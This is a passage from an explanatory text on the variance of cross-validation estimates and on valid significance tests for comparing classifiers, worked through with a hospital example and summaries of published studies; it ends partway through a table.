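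Stratifying reduces the variance more when the classifier makes more mistakes on one class than on the other. Eve and colleagues compared stratified and ordinary random splits on their tissue images, half of which showed cancer. For three networks that had learned the task, stratifying made no detectable difference. A fourth network, ViT-B/16, often learned almost nothing and gave nearly the same prediction for every image, so its accuracy rose and fell with the share of cancer images in the test set. Stratifying halved the variance of its accuracy on a single split. It also cut the variance of its log-loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions, by a factor of 48.

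Neither result comes from a dataset with a rare class, where class proportions vary most across random folds. Eve and colleagues still recommend stratifying the folds in every classification task, because it takes almost no extra work and did not detectably raise the variance in any of their runs. When each patient has several rows that must stay in the same fold, exact stratification may be impossible.

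### The variance of an average over many splits

Suppose a researcher makes K random splits and averages the K accuracies. Let s² be the variance of the accuracy from one split, and c the covariance between the accuracies from any two splits. Both describe how the results would vary if the researcher could start again with new patients. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, which here means K variances and K(K − 1) covariances. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

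[K s² + K(K − 1)c] / K² = s²/K + ((K − 1)/K) c.

Nadeau and Bengio published this formula in 2003, and Eve and colleagues build on it. As K grows, s²/K shrinks towards zero and the other part approaches c. The variance s² includes the luck of a particular split, such as a test set with many hard-to-classify patients. This luck differs between splits, so it averages out. The covariance c comes from the 100 patients that all the splits share, so adding more splits doesn't reduce it.

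Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a rough value for c. Two random test sets of 20 patients, drawn from the same 100, share four patients on average, or 20% of each set. If a patient's result did not depend on which classifier made the prediction, these shared patients would be the only source of covariance, and c would be 0.2s². In general, c would equal s² times the fraction of patients used for testing. For a true accuracy of 75%, this value of c gives the following standard deviations.

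| Random splits | Standard deviation of the average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 4.4 points |
| No limit | 4.3 points |

The limit of 4.3 points is the standard deviation for one fixed classifier tested on 100 new patients. Under this approximation, endless repetition would reach the limit by using all the test information in the 100 patients. A single K-fold run would reach it without repetition, because it tests every patient exactly once.

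The real c is usually larger, because the splits also share training data. A set of 100 unrepresentative patients produces poor classifiers in every split, which lowers all the scores together. Eve and colleagues removed this effect by subtracting each classifier's true performance from its measured score. The remaining covariance was typically between a tenth and a thousandth of the original, so in their experiments most of c came from the shared training data.

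The researcher cannot see c in the results of a single run, because luck that affects all the splits equally does not make their scores differ. The variance among the K scores is on average only s² − c. A standard error based on this variance divided by K therefore leaves out c, which does not shrink as K grows. With 50 random splits and c = 0.2s², the estimated variance of the mean score is 0.016s², while the true variance is 0.216s², so the error bar is only 27% as wide as it should be.

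### The error at 100 patients

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how large these errors are in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers to predict a diagnosis or a mental task from scans. Across 642 studies in his survey, the median sample size was 89.

He simulated cases from two overlapping groups, with the overlap chosen so that a linear classifier would be about 75% accurate. He then estimated the classifier's accuracy by cross-validation and compared the estimate with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He did this 1,000 times for each sample size and each of two schemes, leave-one-out and 50 random splits that each held out 20% of the cases for testing.

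The error was about ±15 points with 30 cases, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300, and ±3 with 1,000. These ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so one estimate in ten falls outside them.

Real data gave similar results. In earlier work on brain scans, Varoquaux and colleagues had set aside half of each dataset and run cross-validation on the other half. At the same percentiles, the cross-validated accuracy differed from the accuracy on the held-out half by at least 10 points in either direction, although the held-out accuracy was itself a noisy estimate. In a public contest to predict schizophrenia from scans, the organisers scored every entry on two test sets of 30 and 28 people. An entry's two scores commonly differed by up to 15 points.

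Most of the error in the simulation came from the test cases. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible fixed rule, which needs no training, the errors were very similar. Leave-one-out and random splits were equally accurate with this rule, but leave-one-out did somewhat worse with the trained classifier. This fits the explanation that leave-one-out trains nearly identical classifiers, which make the same mistakes.

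He also calculated the error bars that a researcher would get from the spread across folds, and set them beside the actual errors.

| Cases | Leave-one-out: from the folds | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: from the splits | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

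For random splits, the error bars were only 26% as wide as they should have been, close to the 27% the variance formula gives. For leave-one-out they were 73% as wide. Each leave-one-out fold is a single patient, so the spread across folds gives almost the same error bar as the binomial formula. That error bar leaves out only the effect of the shared training data. Random splits gave more accurate estimates than leave-one-out, but their error bars were much further from the correct width because the calculation divides by 50, as if the 50 overlapping splits were separate experiments.

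Errors of this size also make it easy to find an impressive result by trying several methods of analysis. Varoquaux took scans of one person looking at faces and places and inverted the labels in every other session, so that no classifier should have beaten 50%. He then ran nearly 50 standard analyses. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions, one analysis reached 71%. (A later section deals with choosing the best of several classifiers.)

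### How much repetition helps

Varoquaux argued that only larger samples, not better cross-validation, would solve the problem. Eve and colleagues, including Varoquaux, later examined how much extra computing can help when the sample is fixed.

They express the benefit as a "sample gain", the factor by which a single hold-out test set would have to grow to give an estimate as steady as the average over K splits. Before calculating the variance, they subtract each classifier's true performance from its measured performance, so the gain reflects only the noise from testing and not differences in how well the classifiers learned.

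To measure each classifier's true performance almost exactly, the researchers needed far more data than a small study has. They used simulated data, 294,912 tissue images, and 650,000 Yelp reviews, and set most of each dataset aside for this measurement. They repeatedly drew small study sets from the rest, treating each as all the data a researcher had. They split each study set up to 200 times in the simulations and 20 times on real data, always holding out 20% for testing.

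| Procedure | Data | Gain after 5 splits | After 20 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Simulated | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees (an average of many decision trees) | Simulated | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | Simulated | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features | Simulated | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| DenseNet121 | Tissue images | 4.7 | 7.8 | – |
| WideResNet101 | Tissue images | 5.3 | 11.1 | – |
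| BERT | Yelp reviews | 3.7 | 7.4 | – |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Yelp reviews | 3.6 | 11.1 | – |

The simulated tasks involved predicting a number, so those gains refer to squared error, not accuracy. The real-data figures are imprecise because each comes from only 50 study sets. The 95% interval for each gain of 11.1 runs from 7.9 to 16.7.

Ridge regression's gain of about 5 is what the approximation above predicts. The test set is a fifth of the data, so testing on every patient is equivalent to using five test sets. Ridge regression is stable, meaning its classifiers make nearly the same errors whichever patients they train on.

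Random features, a regression on randomly generated transformations of the inputs, produces a noticeably different model each time it is trained. Chance therefore partly determines which borderline cases a model gets wrong, and averaging over many models removes this noise too. The gain for random features can exceed 5 because a single split is a noisier measurement for this method. The larger gain does not mean that the data contain more information than the patients provide.

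Eve and colleagues also compared two ways of using 20 training runs on a study set with 100 training cases. Training once on each of 20 different splits gave a standard deviation 1.7 to 2 times smaller than training 20 times on one fixed split with different seeds.

Very small samples benefit less from repeated splitting. With 5 to 10 training cases, 20 splits gave gains of 2.2 to 4.0 in the simulations. When there are so few cases, a case tested in one split strongly influences training in the others, so the results of the splits are more correlated.

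### Deciding when to stop

Because procedures differ so much, Eve and colleagues propose a statistic, the redundancy, that indicates after a few splits whether more are worthwhile. It uses the cases that appear in the test sets of two different splits. The researcher calculates how strongly the two classifiers' errors on these cases correlate, averages the correlation over all pairs of splits, and multiplies it by the share of data used for testing. If ω is the redundancy, the gain after K splits is roughly

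K / (1 + (K − 1)ω).

This is the design-effect formula from the previous section, with splits in place of a patient's recordings. If the classifiers always make the same errors, the correlation is 1 and ω equals the test share of 0.2. Twenty splits then give a gain of 4.2, and the gain can't exceed 5 however many splits are used. If the correlation is 0.25, ω is 0.05 and twenty splits give a gain of about 10. The formula leaves out the link between one split's test cases and another's training cases, so it overstates the gain in very small samples.

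The researcher can calculate the redundancy after three splits, or after five for a less noisy estimate. Further splits will add little if the redundancy is close to the test share, but continuing to 20 is reasonable if it is low. Eve and colleagues checked this rule on 243 simulated combinations of data and procedure, using a preregistered design. Among the third of runs with the highest redundancy, none belonged to a combination whose gain reached 10 after 20 splits. Low redundancy was less informative, since only about a third of the runs in the lowest group reached a gain of 7. On the tissue images, ranking 36 combinations of network, sample size and measure by redundancy gave nearly the reverse of their order by gain (a rank correlation of −0.90).

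The statistic has two limits that matter for small medical studies. It becomes unreliable below about 20 training cases, when two test sets rarely share enough patients. It also requires a measure that averages over individual cases, so it can't be used with the AUROC, although repeated splitting can.

### Finding the better procedure and proving it

A steadier estimate should make it easier to tell which of two procedures is better. Eve and colleagues tested this on their Yelp comparison, in which BERT is better on average because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally fails to learn. A single split put BERT ahead in only 24% of the study sets. Enlarging the test set did not help, because it only measured the same training run more precisely. Averaging over 20 splits, which usually included some of the failures, put BERT ahead in 56%. This is a clear improvement (P = 0.0025) but still little better than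 chance, because the true difference in means was only about 0.6 points.

Classifiers were much easier to rank when their accuracies differed more. With 400 training images of tissue, MobileNetV2 was on average 3.9 points more accurate than WideResNet101. A single split ranked the two correctly in 78% of the 50 study sets, and 20 splits did so in all of them.

Eve and colleagues then tested whether a researcher with only one of these study sets would find the difference statistically significant. They applied the corrected resampled t-test, which accounts for overlap between splits (a later section explains it), to the scores from 2 to 20 splits. For MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101 at 400 images, the test detected the difference in only 10% of the study sets after 20 splits, even though the average difference had the correct sign in every set.

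The test mostly did worse in the other comparisons. In 14 comparisons between networks at various sample sizes, the two networks differed reliably across the 50 study sets. In nine of these, the test never detected the difference after 20 splits. Power was highest, at about 0.3, with 640 training images and differences of around 4 points. Where power rose with more splits, it levelled off after about 5 or 10.

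The same c that limits the average also causes this. The test estimates the variance of the mean difference by multiplying the variance among the splits by the sum of 1/K and the ratio of test cases to training cases, which was 0.25 here. Adding splits shrinks 1/K but leaves the 0.25 unchanged. Once K is large, the result depends only on the mean difference and on how much the difference varies from split to split, and both settle at values fixed by the study set.

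Part of the low power may come from the test being conservative. When Eve and colleagues compared each network with itself, the test found a difference in less than 3% of runs on average, below its nominal rate of 5%. A better-calibrated test might detect somewhat more differences, but it would still be uncertain whether these particular images are typical.

### Doubts about repeated cross-validation

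Vanwinckelen and Blockeel argued that repeating cross-validation often wastes computation. They pointed out that repetition brings the estimate closer to the average over all possible ways of dividing the dataset into folds, but this average may not be close to the accuracy of the classifier trained on all the data.

They tested this on nine large public datasets. From each they drew 200 cases, trained a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier, and measured the true accuracy of both on the remaining cases. They then estimated the accuracy from the 200 cases alone, using 10-fold cross-validation run once, ten times and thirty times, and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time. The interval contained the true accuracy for 14 of the 18 pairs of dataset and classifier after one run, 5 after ten runs and 2 after thirty. Samples of 1,000 cases gave almost the same pattern, with 15 correct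 intervals after one run and 5 after thirty.

The intervals failed because they became too narrow. Their widths match what the textbook formula gives when every prediction is counted as an independent case, so ten runs on 200 cases count as 2,000 cases. This is the same mistake as treating 1,000 recordings from 20 patients as 1,000 patients.

The estimates themselves improved, mostly in the first ten runs. Averaged over the 18 cases, the gap between estimated and true accuracy was 3.6 points after one run, 2.9 after ten, and still 2.9 after thirty. For the decision tree on a set of handwritten digits, the estimate rose from 63.5% to 68.3% after ten runs and 68.5% after thirty, while the true accuracy was 75.6%. The estimate was still about seven points too low after repetition had removed most of the luck in how the data were divided into folds.

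Vanwinckelen and Blockeel attribute part of the remaining error to the smaller training sets, and most of the estimates were indeed too low. But training set size can explain only a little of the digits result. The tree's accuracy rose by about seven points when the sample grew from 200 to 1,000 cases, so training on 180 cases instead of 200 probably lowered it by about half a point. Most of the gap must come from which 200 cases were sampled.

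Eve and colleagues tell researchers to "split repeatedly". This seems to contradict Vanwinckelen and Blockeel's advice because the two papers start from different baselines. Eve and colleagues measure most of their reported gains against a single hold-out split that tests a fifth of the data, and five or more splits would improve on that anyway. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel start from a complete 10-fold run, which has already tested every case once.

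One experiment by Eve and colleagues is closer to the second baseline. They ran 5-fold cross-validation on the tissue images and repeated it on new folds. Going from one complete run to four raised the sample gain from 6.3 to 6.6 for DenseNet121, from 3.9 to 7.1 for MobileNetV2, and from 5.0 to 8.5 for WideResNet101. The margins of error are wide, but these figures suggest that repeating a complete run reduces the test noise modestly at best, which is compatible with the drop from 3.6 to 2.9 points.

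The papers also measure different things. Eve and colleagues subtract each classifier's true performance and study only the noise from testing, while Vanwinckelen and Blockeel measure the whole gap between the estimate and the accuracy of one trained classifier. Neither paper claims that repetition makes up for having too few patients. Eve and colleagues describe c as a floor set by the finite dataset, and it limited their own significance tests.

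Repeating cross-validation can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. On nursery, one of the nine datasets, a single run put the decision tree 1.5 points ahead of naive Bayes, and thirty repeats put it 1.8 points ahead, but naive Bayes was 4 points better on the remaining cases.

The hospital would still benefit from repeating 10-fold cross-validation a few times, training A and B on the same folds each time. If A's lead is 6 points in one run and 1 point in the next, much of it depends on how the patients were split into folds, and the average is a better guide than either run. If the lead stays near 6 points, it does not depend on the folds, but it could still reverse with another 100 patients.

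## Why ordinary significance tests on fold scores go wrong

If A's lead stays near 6 points each time the hospital repeats cross-validation, the obvious next step is a significance test, usually a paired t-test. Researchers take the difference between A and B in each fold, average these differences, and divide the average by its standard error. The test assumes that the differences are independent. But the training sets for different folds share patients, so the differences are usually correlated, and the test then gives too many significant results when A and B perform equally well.

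### The t-test on the running example

Each patient is scored +1, −1 or 0 as before, so the variance of one patient's score is 0.22 − 0.06², or 0.216. The difference in one fold is the average of ten such scores. If the ten are independent, its variance is 0.0216 and its standard deviation is 0.147, so A's lead typically varies by about 15 percentage points from fold to fold.

Suppose the hospital sees exactly this spread in its ten folds. The standard error is 0.147/√10 = 0.0465, and t is 0.06/0.0465, or about 1.3. With nine degrees of freedom, P is about 0.23, so the difference is not significant.

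The hospital then shuffles the patients into new folds and repeats the whole run. If the average and the spread stay the same, the test gives these results:

| Runs of 10-fold cross-validation | Patients | Fold differences | t | P | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.23 | −4.5 to 16.5 points |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.5 to 11.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 4.1 | 0.0001 | 3.1 to 8.9 points |
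| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 13 | Below 10⁻³⁰ | 5.1 to 6.9 points |

The lead becomes significant after three runs, even though the hospital has added no patients. After a hundred runs, the interval is as narrow as one from 10,000 independent patients. Even a lead of 1 point would become significant after about 85 runs. Two procedures that are equally good in general will almost always differ slightly on any 100 patients, so with enough runs nearly every pair will come out significantly different.

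### Two statistics for three unknowns

The ten results from a single run are also correlated, partly because the patients tested in one fold are in the training data for the other nine. As with random splits, the t-test calculates its standard error only from the spread between the results, and luck that the folds share hardly affects that spread.

As Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, the fold differences have three unknowns: their true mean, their true variance σ² and the correlation ρ between folds. The data provide only two statistics, the sample mean and the sample variance. The sample variance is on average σ²(1 − ρ), so the same value could come from a small true variance with no correlation or a larger true variance with high correlation.

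These possibilities lead to very different standard errors. The hospital's observed spread of 0.147 implies a standard error of 4.7 points if ρ is 0, 5.7 points if ρ is 0.05, and 8.7 points if ρ is 0.2. The corresponding t values are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. We can't tell from the ten numbers which value of ρ is right, but the ordinary t-test assumes that it is 0.

### Why no formula fixes this for all data

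Even with the individual patients' results instead of the fold averages, a researcher cannot in general recover the correlation, as Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. Their theorem is that no estimator calculated from the cross-validation errors is unbiased for the variance of the cross-validated average under every possible distribution of the data. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many datasets equals the true value. The theorem applies to the accuracy of one procedure and to the difference between two.

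The proof begins with the covariances between patients' scores. Because the researcher assigns patients to folds at random, only three different values are possible. Each score has the same variance, v. Two patients in the same fold have covariance ω, because the same trained classifiers judged both. Two patients in different folds have covariance γ, which comes from the overlap between folds. With n patients and m in each fold, the variance of the average is

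v/n + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ.

For 100 patients in folds of ten, the variance of the average is 0.01v + 0.09ω + 0.90γ. The covariance between folds, γ, has by far the largest weight because most pairs of patients are in different folds. If ω is 0, a γ of about 1% of v doubles the variance of the average.

Bengio and Grandvalet then consider what an unbiased estimator would have to look like. The variance contains only second-order quantities, so the estimator can use only squares of scores and products of two scores. These products come in three kinds, with the following expected values, where μ is the true mean difference:

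- v + μ² for the square of one patient's score
- ω + μ² for two patients in the same fold
- γ + μ² for two patients in different folds

Let a, b and c be the estimator's total weights on these three kinds. To match the variance formula, they must be 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, which add up to 1. But μ² does not appear in the variance, so the estimator must also cancel it, which requires a + b + c = 0. No estimator can meet both conditions.

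The contradiction disappears if the researcher knows that γ is 0, because the weight c can then take any value, and setting it to −0.10 cancels μ². The researcher knows this when each fold has its own training and test sets, with no patients shared between folds, but a small study has too little data for that. Two-fold cross-validation doesn't meet this condition, because each training set serves as the test set for the other, even though the two training sets have no patients in common.

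Repeating the splits doesn't help, because measuring how much an average varies takes several independent averages, and one dataset provides only one.

The theorem still allows methods that are biased but useful, or that assume something about the correlation. Bates and colleagues point out that it also does not rule out estimating the variance by changing the cross-validation procedure. The next section describes tests that use these approaches.

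### How far off the error bars are

The theorem doesn't give the size of the bias, so Bengio and Grandvalet simulated 10-fold cross-validation of a linear regression with 30 inputs. In small samples, the covariance between folds made up a large part of the variance of the average. It mattered much less in large samples, because the fitted regression was nearly the same for every training set. But when they added outliers to the data, this covariance contributed about as much as the variance of the individual errors, even with 20 training cases for each parameter. A large sample therefore doesn't guarantee that the ordinary error bar is right.

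Bates and colleagues simulated a problem closer to small medical studies, with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of them related to the outcome. They trained a logistic regression that penalises large coefficients, estimated its error by 10-fold cross-validation, and calculated the usual 90% confidence interval from the 90 individual errors. The interval should miss the true error 10% of the time, but it missed 31% of the time. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

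That interval was for the error of the classifier trained on all 90 cases. An interval's coverage also depends on which error it is meant to contain. In a simulated linear regression with 100 cases and 20 features, the usual intervals contained the average error over many training sets more often than the error of the fitted model. A hospital that takes the interval to describe the classifier it will install is therefore likely to be even more overconfident than if it took the interval to describe the average error.

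The factor of 2.65 does not apply directly to the difference between A and B, because some of the shared luck affects both procedures equally and cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of one. They also cite proofs that certain standard errors become valid in large samples if the procedure is stable, meaning that small changes in the training data hardly alter its predictions. It is unclear how far those proofs apply to small samples with many features, where procedures are often unstable.

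### How often the tests find a difference that isn't there

In 1998, Dietterich measured the type I error rates of five common or proposed tests. He advised against ever using two of them because their rates were so high in some situations. One compares the accuracies as two separate proportions, and the other is a paired t-test on the results of several random splits into training and test sets. A paired t-test on 10-fold cross-validation had a somewhat elevated rate. McNemar's test and a new test based on five runs of two-fold cross-validation had low rates.

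The t-test on 10-fold cross-validation was also the most powerful of the five tests, which may help explain its popularity. Part of that advantage may come from its standard error being too small, which makes a significant result more likely whether or not the classifiers really differ.

Zeng and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale in a preprint posted in May 2026. To count type I errors, they needed pairs of procedures that were equally good by design. They used four large datasets, with tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and predicting a person's age from the volumes of brain regions. They drew a sample of 100 to 2,000 cases from each dataset and made two copies of it. They then shuffled the labels of the same share of cases in both copies, say 10%, but chose the cases independently for each copy. They trained one algorithm on both copies, using the same folds,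 and tested the resulting models on the original labels.

Both copies contained the same amount of noise, so neither had an advantage on average. A test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 5% of samples. Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on up to 100 non-overlapping samples for each of 420 combinations of dataset, sample size, share of shuffled labels and tuning method. They applied the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the fold differences instead of their sizes.

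With one run of 10-fold cross-validation, ordinary significance tests falsely found a difference about 19% of the time on average, nearly four times the nominal rate of 5%. The rate was clearly above 5% in about 64% of the scenarios. With 30 runs, the average rose to 77%, and the rate was clearly too high in every scenario. The rate kept rising towards 100% as the number of runs increased.

The correlation arises because, if the shuffled labels in one copy happen to do less harm, they do less harm in nearly all the training sets drawn from that copy, so the same model tends to win fold after fold. The 19% is an average over comparisons built this way, and the rate for two real procedures could be higher or lower. Dietterich's results at least point in the same direction.

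Some researchers run the significance test on individual test cases instead of fold averages. On a dataset of metabolic networks, Zeng and colleagues found that this raised the type I error rate from 24% to 38% for a single run, and from 81% to 84% for 30 runs. A test on individual cases ignores both γ and ω, the covariance between patients in the same fold, whereas a t-test on fold averages captures ω because ω makes the averages vary more.

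### How the choice of folds changes the answer

Researchers can usually choose the number of folds and repetitions. In *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) studied how this choice affects P values. They used brain scans from three public datasets to classify Alzheimer's disease, autism and the sex of children. In each fold they trained a logistic regression, then made two altered versions, one by adding a random vector to its coefficients and one by subtracting the same vector. They compared the two versions with a paired t-test and repeated this 100 times for each combination of folds and repetitions.

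P values fell as the number of folds and repetitions rose. On the children's scans, increasing the repetitions from one to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average, while increasing the folds from 2 to 50 raised it by 7 points.

These shares may include some real differences as well as type I errors. Jafrasteh and colleagues used the same random vector in every fold of a comparison, so one version could be slightly better than the other for that vector, even though neither had an advantage on average over all vectors. But repetition adds no new people to the sample, so it cannot justify such a large increase in significant results.

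They then compared five ordinary procedures, including a random forest and a small neural network, with four tests, each under 25 combinations of fold and repetition counts. On the children's scans, each of the ten pairs of procedures differed significantly in at least one of the 100 analyses, but no pair did in all of them. A researcher who wanted a significant result could therefore have found one for any pair by trying different settings.

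Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest that researchers who have only one dataset should at least consistently use McNemar's test or DeLong's test (which compares two AUROCs) on the pooled predictions from all folds. The results of these tests depended less on the number of folds, which makes them harder to manipulate. That doesn't make them valid, because both treat the pooled predictions as independent. When Zeng and colleagues tried DeLong's test on data about forest types, its type I error rate was 21% for a single run of 10-fold cross-validation, compared with 13% for the t-test on fold averages. McNemar's test did well in Dietterich's experiments, but he recommended it for procedures that researchers can run only once, which differs from pooling the predictions of ten classifiers.

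### How common the mistake is

Zeng and colleagues also found 1,875 biomedical papers that used cross-validation to compare models, published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. More than half did not clearly report a significance test or a confidence interval for the comparison, and many others described their method too vaguely to assess or did not use fold results. Of the 210 papers that remained, 204 used a test that assumes independent folds, most often the paired t-test or the Wilcoxon test.

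The 97% figure therefore applies only to the one in nine papers whose test Zeng and colleagues could identify and check. The rest may have done better or worse. A language model made a first pass through the literature, and two people then read each of the 210 papers to confirm which test it used.

The mistake was no less common in journals with higher impact factors or stricter policies, or in papers that shared their data or code. Zeng and colleagues conclude that researchers don't know about the problem, and mention that some of their own team had made the same mistake in earlier work. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparisons between journals are weak evidence for it, because only six papers used a suitable test and even a substantial effect of journal policy would have been hard to detect.

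Zeng and colleagues stress that an invalid test does not make a finding false. Correlation between folds distorts the standard error and the P value but doesn't bias the estimated difference. A large enough difference would therefore remain significant under a valid test. If the correlation between folds were 0.2, for example, the correct t for a single run of 10-fold cross-validation would be a little over half the ordinary one. A reported t of 5 would fall to 2.7, which is still significant, but a reported t of 2.5 would fall to 1.3, which is not.

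## Tests that allow for overlapping folds

One run of cross-validation isn't enough to estimate how strongly the folds are correlated, so a valid test has to assume a value for this correlation or split the data so that some of the results are independent. Dietterich proposed a different way of splitting in 1998, while Nadeau and Bengio's 2003 test kept the usual splits and assumed a value. Researchers have since refined both ideas, but every version has a drawback, usually lower power or smaller training sets.

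### The 5×2 cross-validation t-test

Dietterich's test uses five runs of two-fold cross-validation. In each run, the researcher divides the patients at random into two halves, trains both procedures on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. Run i gives two differences in accuracy, dᵢ₁ and dᵢ₂, with a sample variance of sᵢ² = (dᵢ₁ − dᵢ₂)²/2. The test statistic is

t = d₁₁ / √[(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5],

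which the researcher compares with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

Using two folds avoids most of the overlap, but each half of the data still serves as both a training set and a test set, and all five runs reuse the same patients. The test assumes that d₁₁ and the five variances are independent, which is only approximately true.

The test's main weakness is that its numerator uses the difference from only one half of one run. The other nine differences only help to estimate the spread, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the test's low power to this waste. Suppose the hospital sees a 6-point lead in that half, and the procedures disagree on 22% of patients as before. With 50 patients in each half, the standard deviation of one difference is 6.6 points, so t is 0.9 and P is about 0.40. The lead would have to be about 17 points to be significant. If A's true advantage is 6 points,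 the test detects it only about 11% of the time, compared with 25% for McNemar's test on 100 new patients.

Alpaydin's 5×2 F-test, published in 1999, uses all ten differences. It divides the sum of their squares by twice the sum of the five variances and compares the result with an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, it detected more real differences than the t-test and controlled the type I error rate. Both tests train each classifier on only half the patients.

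### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio changed only the standard error of the ordinary t-test. Let J be the number of fold results, S² their sample variance, and n_train and n_test the numbers of patients in each training and test set. The ordinary test divides the mean difference by √(S²/J). The corrected test divides it by

√[(1/J + n_test/n_train) S²]

and uses a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

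The extra term accounts for the covariance that the ordinary standard error omits. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, multiplying S² by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) gives, on average, the true variance of the mean difference. Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ as the share of the data in each test set, as described earlier. When each test fold has 10 of the 100 patients, ρ is 0.1 and ρ/(1 − ρ) is 10/90, or n_test/n_train.

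For ten runs of 10-fold cross-validation in the running example, J is 100 and S² is 0.0216. The factor is 1/100 + 10/90, or 0.121, so the standard error is √(0.121 × 0.0216), or 5.1 percentage points. A's lead of 6 points then gives a t of 1.2 and a P of about 0.24, compared with a t of 4.1 and a P of 0.0001 from the ordinary test.

| Runs of 10-fold cross-validation | Ordinary t | Corrected t | Corrected P | Corrected 95% interval for A's lead |
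|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | −9.3 to 21.3 points |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.29 | −5.4 to 17.4 points |
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0.24 | −4.1 to 16.1 points |
| 100 | 13 | 1.2 | 0.22 | −3.7 to 15.7 points |

The interval narrows over the first ten runs but hardly changes over the next ninety. The standard error stays above 4.9 points however many runs the hospital adds, because 1/J approaches zero but 10/90 remains. Testing two finished classifiers on 90 new patients would also give a standard error of 4.9 points.

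The test fails when the true correlation differs from the assumed one, and the hospital can't check whether it does. If ρ were 0.2 in the running example, ten runs would give a significant result in about 18% of comparisons between equally good procedures. If ρ were 0.05, they would do so in less than 1%, and the test would miss real differences it could have found.

Nadeau and Bengio derived their value of ρ for random splits, in which two test sets usually share some patients. The derivation does not strictly apply to a single run of K-fold cross-validation, because its test folds share no patients. Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, cite experiments by Bouckaert in which the correction worked for cross-validation too. They add that when cross-validation is repeated, test sets from different runs overlap,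 which introduces a further correlation that researchers usually ignore.

Some researchers average the ten folds within each run, then enter the run averages into the corrected test's formula as if they were fold results. This common mistake makes the test invalid again, because every run tests the same patients and run averages are therefore much more strongly correlated than fold results. If A's average lead is 6 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the misapplied formula gives a t of 6.5 and a P of about 0.0001. Zeng and colleagues found high type I error rates with this version, and they recommend that papers state exactly how many values went into the test.

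### Whether another random split gives the same verdict

Two researchers who divide the same patients differently can get different results from the same test, even if the test has the right type I error rate. Bouckaert and Frank (2004) studied this problem in *Evaluating the Replicability of Significance Tests for Comparing Learning Algorithms*. They say a test has low replicability if its result depends heavily on how the data are randomly divided. They repeated several tests on standard datasets with new random divisions and measured how often the results agreed.

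The 5×2 t-test had low replicability because its numerator is a single difference, d₁₁, which depends on how the patients are split. In the running example, the choice of which 50 patients form the first half would make d₁₁ vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, even if the training set had no effect on a classifier's answers. On the same 100 patients, one researcher might get a lead of 13 points for A and another a lead of 1 point for B.

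Bouckaert and Frank obtained good replicability with 100 random splits and the corrected t-test, but they recommended ten runs of 10-fold cross-validation, which gave better replicability. With ten runs, every patient is tested exactly ten times, so the average doesn't depend on which patients happened to be tested most often. Using ten runs also makes it harder for researchers to reshuffle the folds until a difference becomes significant.

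### Showing that two procedures are practically equal

The hospital's P of 0.24 doesn't show that A and B are equally good, since the interval includes a 16-point lead for A. To find out how likely the true difference is to be negligible, the hospital can use Corani and Benavoli's Bayesian correlated t-test, which gives a probability distribution for that difference.

Corani and Benavoli model the fold differences as normally distributed, with mean μ, variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. They proved that the maximum likelihood estimate of ρ is always 0, whatever the fold results are, so they used Nadeau and Bengio's value instead.

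The method also needs a prior, which describes what the researcher believes about μ and σ² before seeing the data. With a flat prior on μ, under which all differences are equally plausible, the resulting distribution for μ is a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the observed mean difference and scaled by the corrected standard error. The probability that A is better is then one minus the one-sided P value of the corrected t-test. For the hospital, this is 1 − 0.12, or 88%.

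The calculation is therefore the same as before, but the hospital can now find the probability that the difference falls within any range. A region of practical equivalence is the range of differences that a user would treat as no difference, and the user should choose it before seeing the results. If the hospital would not care about a difference of 2 points or less, the probability that A and B are practically equal is the area under the distribution between −2 and +2.

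The table applies this to ten runs of 10-fold cross-validation in four situations. It assumes that the scores vary as much from patient to patient as in the running example, so the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients.

| Patients | A's observed lead | Two-sided P | A better by more than 2 points | Within 2 points | B better by more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
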